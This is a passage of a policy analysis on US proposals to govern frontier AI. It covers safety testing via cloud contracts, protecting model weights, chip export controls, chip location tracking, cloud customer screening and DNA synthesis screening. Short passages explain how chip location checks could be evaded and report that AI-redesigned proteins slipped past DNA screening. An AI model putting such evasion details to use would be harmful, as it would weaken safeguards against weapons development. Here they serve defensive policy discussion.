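Matheny proposed making the tests compulsory through the government's contracts with cloud companies. A clause could require the provider to impose safety testing on any customer that trains a large model, even one with no government dealings. Lofgren noted that only about three private companies had enough computing power for the largest models, so a few contracts might have covered much of the industry.

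Matheny cited the Common Rule as a precedent. This federal policy protects people who take part in research, chiefly through informed consent and review by an ethics board. In April he cited it in support of customer checks. In June, when Lieu asked about making federal contractors follow the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, he cited it in support of safety testing.

The Common Rule is a weaker precedent than Matheny made it sound. It applies to research that the government funds, including the work of partners on the same project, but not automatically to those partners' other work. In 2015 the government proposed extending it to some clinical trials without federal funding, but dropped that proposal from the final rule in 2017. Matheny's clause, by contrast, would have applied to customers whose work was unrelated to the federal contract.

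Courts might also have blocked the clause. Several federal courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors in 2021 and 2022, finding that it exceeded his powers over procurement. The clause also would not have covered developers that trained models in their own data centres, unless they sold to the government. Its main advantage was that the government could have tried it without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

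Neither president took this approach. Biden's order required developers to report the results of their tests, and the Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute to run its own. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

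The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks and foreign models. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement but could not delay their release.

Government testing remains voluntary under Trump's June 2026 order. The government therefore does much of the technical work Matheny wanted but has little power to compel companies. This arrangement is useful while the leading companies cooperate, but officials cannot insist on testing if one of them is in a hurry. The order also does not require the risk assessment before training.

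### Guarding the weights

Matheny's request for measures to protect models from theft was the most conventional of the three, because the government already sets security terms for its suppliers. In his April statement he asked the Pentagon to require strong cybersecurity in its contracts with AI developers, and in June he extended this to federal contracts generally. Nobody at either hearing opposed the request, and when Peters asked about priorities for investment, Matheny ranked security at the leading laboratories second, after attracting foreign talent.

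He did not describe what adequate security would look like. RAND did so a year later in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, among them Alstott. The report identified 38 distinct ways in which an attacker might obtain a model's weights and set out five levels of protection according to the attacker:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
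| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber forces |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and having outsiders test the defences. RAND judged that protecting the weights from the most capable states would need far more investment over the following years.

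In July 2023 seven AI developers promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights and test models before release. Nvidia endorsed the same commitments on the day Dally testified. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with RAND's levels, rising to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.

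Anthropic designed those protections mainly against attackers without a state's resources, and excluded the most sophisticated state programmes from their scope. Matheny's concern in 2023 was theft by US adversaries, which corresponds to RAND's top two levels. A company acting alone may be unable to afford those levels of security while its competitors spend less, which is a good argument for a common requirement.

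Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft among other risks, and to write it into its contracts. This is very close to what Matheny asked the Armed Services subcommittee for in April 2023. The Pentagon also has more leverage than it did then, because in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the requirement binds a company only through its contract, so a developer can avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon.

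California's SB 53 applies whether or not a developer has federal customers. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased model weights, and the state can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply even if it has prepared only for attacks by criminals and not by a foreign intelligence service.

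## Controls on AI chips, cloud computing and synthetic DNA

Matheny's remaining proposals put duties on suppliers. He wanted the government to monitor the companies that sell AI chips and the cloud companies that rent them out, regardless of who develops the models. His March statement's only request on biology was for more money, but two administrations have since worked on a similar check on companies that make synthetic DNA.

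### The chip requests

In March 2023 Matheny asked the security agencies to treat the high-performance computers used for AI as critical infrastructure "that can be stolen or subverted". He wanted to track their location and use for that reason.

In April, Matheny called for strong export controls but wanted licences for harmless uses of chips that could be "remotely throttled". A foreign hospital, for example, might then get chips that the United States could throttle if they turned up in a weapons laboratory.

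Matheny wanted cloud contracts to require customer checks on everyone who trained a large model, American or foreign. One of his research "moonshots" was to build controls into chips to prevent anyone from training such a model without security safeguards.

The requested measures cover gaps in one another. An export ban can stop a chip sale but not a later resale, which tracking the chips might catch. Neither measure covers companies that rent computing power over the internet, so cloud customers need to be checked too.

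### Export controls before and after the testimony

Matheny was defending export controls that were already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security had imposed the main US controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, more than four months before his first hearing.

The bureau tightened the chip controls in October 2023. It began requiring a licence for controlled chips going to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese firm could no longer get around the controls by buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

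The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which also contained the licence requirement for model weights, went much further. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration abandoned it that May after protests from industry and allied governments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The bureau formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

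For those 18 months, exporters could not be sure which older rules were still in force. The bureau had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned firms abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Trump administration also loosened the controls on chip sales to China. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weakened to meet the export limits. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for the more powerful H200 case by case since 15 January 2026, having previously presumed it would refuse them. The exporter has to show that there are enough chips for American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment.

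According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the January rule also requires the Chinese buyer to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. The government thus adopted a form of the customer screening Matheny wanted, but in a rule that weakened the export controls he wanted to keep strong. The buyer also has little reason to turn customers away for the US government.

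Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will pay Chinese chipmakers to catch up. They may well be right over ten years. But Matheny feared that an adversary would build a dangerous model with American hardware, and every H200 in China adds to what developers there can train now. The permission matters less now that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

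### How to find a chip, and how to slow it down

Matheny's tracking idea gained new supporters because of smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

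The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in 2025, comes closest to Matheny's March request. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

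A ping-based check uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Its owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) noted that developers had already demonstrated this method of locating chips on Nvidia's H100.

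The check locates whatever device holds the secret key, so its reliability depends on how well the chip prevents someone from copying the key to a decoy device in Singapore. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and then someone has to check in person. The method covers only half of Matheny's request, because a chip's response is the same whatever it is computing.

Remote throttling needs more control over the chip. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described one design, which they called offline licensing, in January 2024. The chip would run at full speed only with a valid digital licence, which would cover a limited amount of use. If the issuer stopped renewing the licence, the chip would slow down or stop. In another design, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so nobody could link thousands of them into a cluster for training a frontier model.

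The research Matheny wanted has advanced further than the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ideas of this kind in October 2023, but the main rules since then have not created the exemption he proposed, which left chipmakers with little commercial reason to build throttles.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected even to the location checks, saying Congress was rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could undermine trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The worry about trust has some basis. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them.

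The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also objected, warning in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips.

The risk of hacking is a strong argument against a remote throttle, because a criminal or hostile state that gained control of it could disable data centres in many countries at once. The argument is weaker against a location check, which only has to report where a chip is and doesn't need any control over what the chip does. A flaw in the location software could still let an attacker in, but so could a flaw in the management software that data centres already run.

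The word "unproven" is also less accurate now. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements. According to Faisal, it announced a year later that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Some of the bill's supporters also have commercial interests. GeoComply, a location-checking company, signed an industry letter supporting the bill and co-wrote a paper urging Congress to pass it.

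Another complaint is that the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 requires only "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The Commerce Department could also choose audits and never require a ping, and it would have up to a year to impose anything. Rehman acknowledges that she has no legal training, but her point about surprise inspections is a good one.

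### Screening customers who rent

A developer in China can train a model on chips rented through a cloud service. The Commerce Department first addressed this in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Matheny had wanted checks on all customers, including Americans. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later.

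A Trump administration rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies if the supplier knows about that use. It also applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers.

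The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. For a single chip, this figure is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

That is close to the 1,000 chips at which Matheny wanted companies to report a cluster, and far below the roughly 100,000 in Biden's order. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore affects Chinese customers who have far too few chips to train a frontier model. It may cover them because their combined computing power could be large, or because running a model also takes chips.

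Morrison Foerster noted that the bureau also counts "linked data centers" as one, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

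The rule does not require cloud companies to screen every customer, but they can hardly comply without finding out who owns their larger customers. Because the rule screens by nationality, an American or European group that wanted to train a dangerous model would pass. Under Matheny's version, that group would at least have been asked what it was doing.

### The December 2026 defence bill

Congress is now close to writing much of this into law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies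 such as ASML in the Netherlands. These machines were the other part of the supply chain that Matheny had named in April 2023.

House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but it had not released the final text as of 4 December. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill.

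### Biosecurity and DNA screening

In March 2023, Matheny asked for more investment in biosecurity because he thought people might use AI to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He did not say what the money should buy. DNA synthesis screening is the policy that has since attracted the most support.

Laboratories routinely order DNA online. A researcher sends a company a file containing the sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Because this step turns a computer design into physical material, screening orders can stop someone who already has the knowledge to cause harm.

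Software compares each order for synthetic DNA with sequences known to come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, as Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. The company also checks that the customer has a legitimate research purpose. Only a small share of sequences are dangerous, so most orders should go through without trouble. More than 30 leading suppliers already screen voluntarily, but suppliers that don't screen have lower costs. This is the main economic argument for requiring all suppliers to screen.

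The White House published a federal framework for screening synthetic DNA orders in April 2024, following Biden's executive order on AI. Under the framework, organisations with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but suppliers attested to their own compliance. In May 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for an enforceable replacement within 90 days. It also called for a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal funding. The replacement framework was published on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

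The new, stricter policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

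As in 2024, the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant, so the policy will help mainly if suppliers find it easier to screen every customer than to sort them by funding. Many probably will, but the policy gives suppliers with only private customers no reason to screen.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which cites an article in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules on benchtop machines apply to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time.

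Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI design tools can propose a sequence that looks different and might do the same thing. Pannu cited a paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025, which found that some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins got past the screening tools then in use. The updated software caught most of them, but not all. The researchers worked only on computers, so they did not establish which designs would function.

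That supports continual testing of the software, a task the new policy assigns to NIST. Screening is still useful, since most people who wanted to misuse DNA would find it easier to order a known sequence than to design a new one that works.

### A law for every supplier

Senators Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers, whether or not the buyer had federal funding. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A statute would be harder to undo than the executive policies, which have already changed once with the presidency.

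In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis mandatory that session. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text. The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They acknowledged that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed" but argued that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. They supported record-keeping because investigators may need to trace orders that looked harmless individually.

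The signatures from AI companies are weaker evidence than they appear, because asking for rules on another industry costs those companies nothing. Executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, and their signatures are stronger evidence because their companies would have to comply. Both companies already screen, so they would benefit from a law that imposed the same cost on competitors that don't. But such a law is meant to keep those competitors from undercutting companies that screen.

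Quartz reported that opponents say deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance could burden small companies. Verified software shared across the industry would ease both problems, though a small supplier would still need people to review the orders the software flags.

By mid-November Congress had passed neither the Senate bill nor a House bill on screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging the sponsors to merge the two and aim for early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
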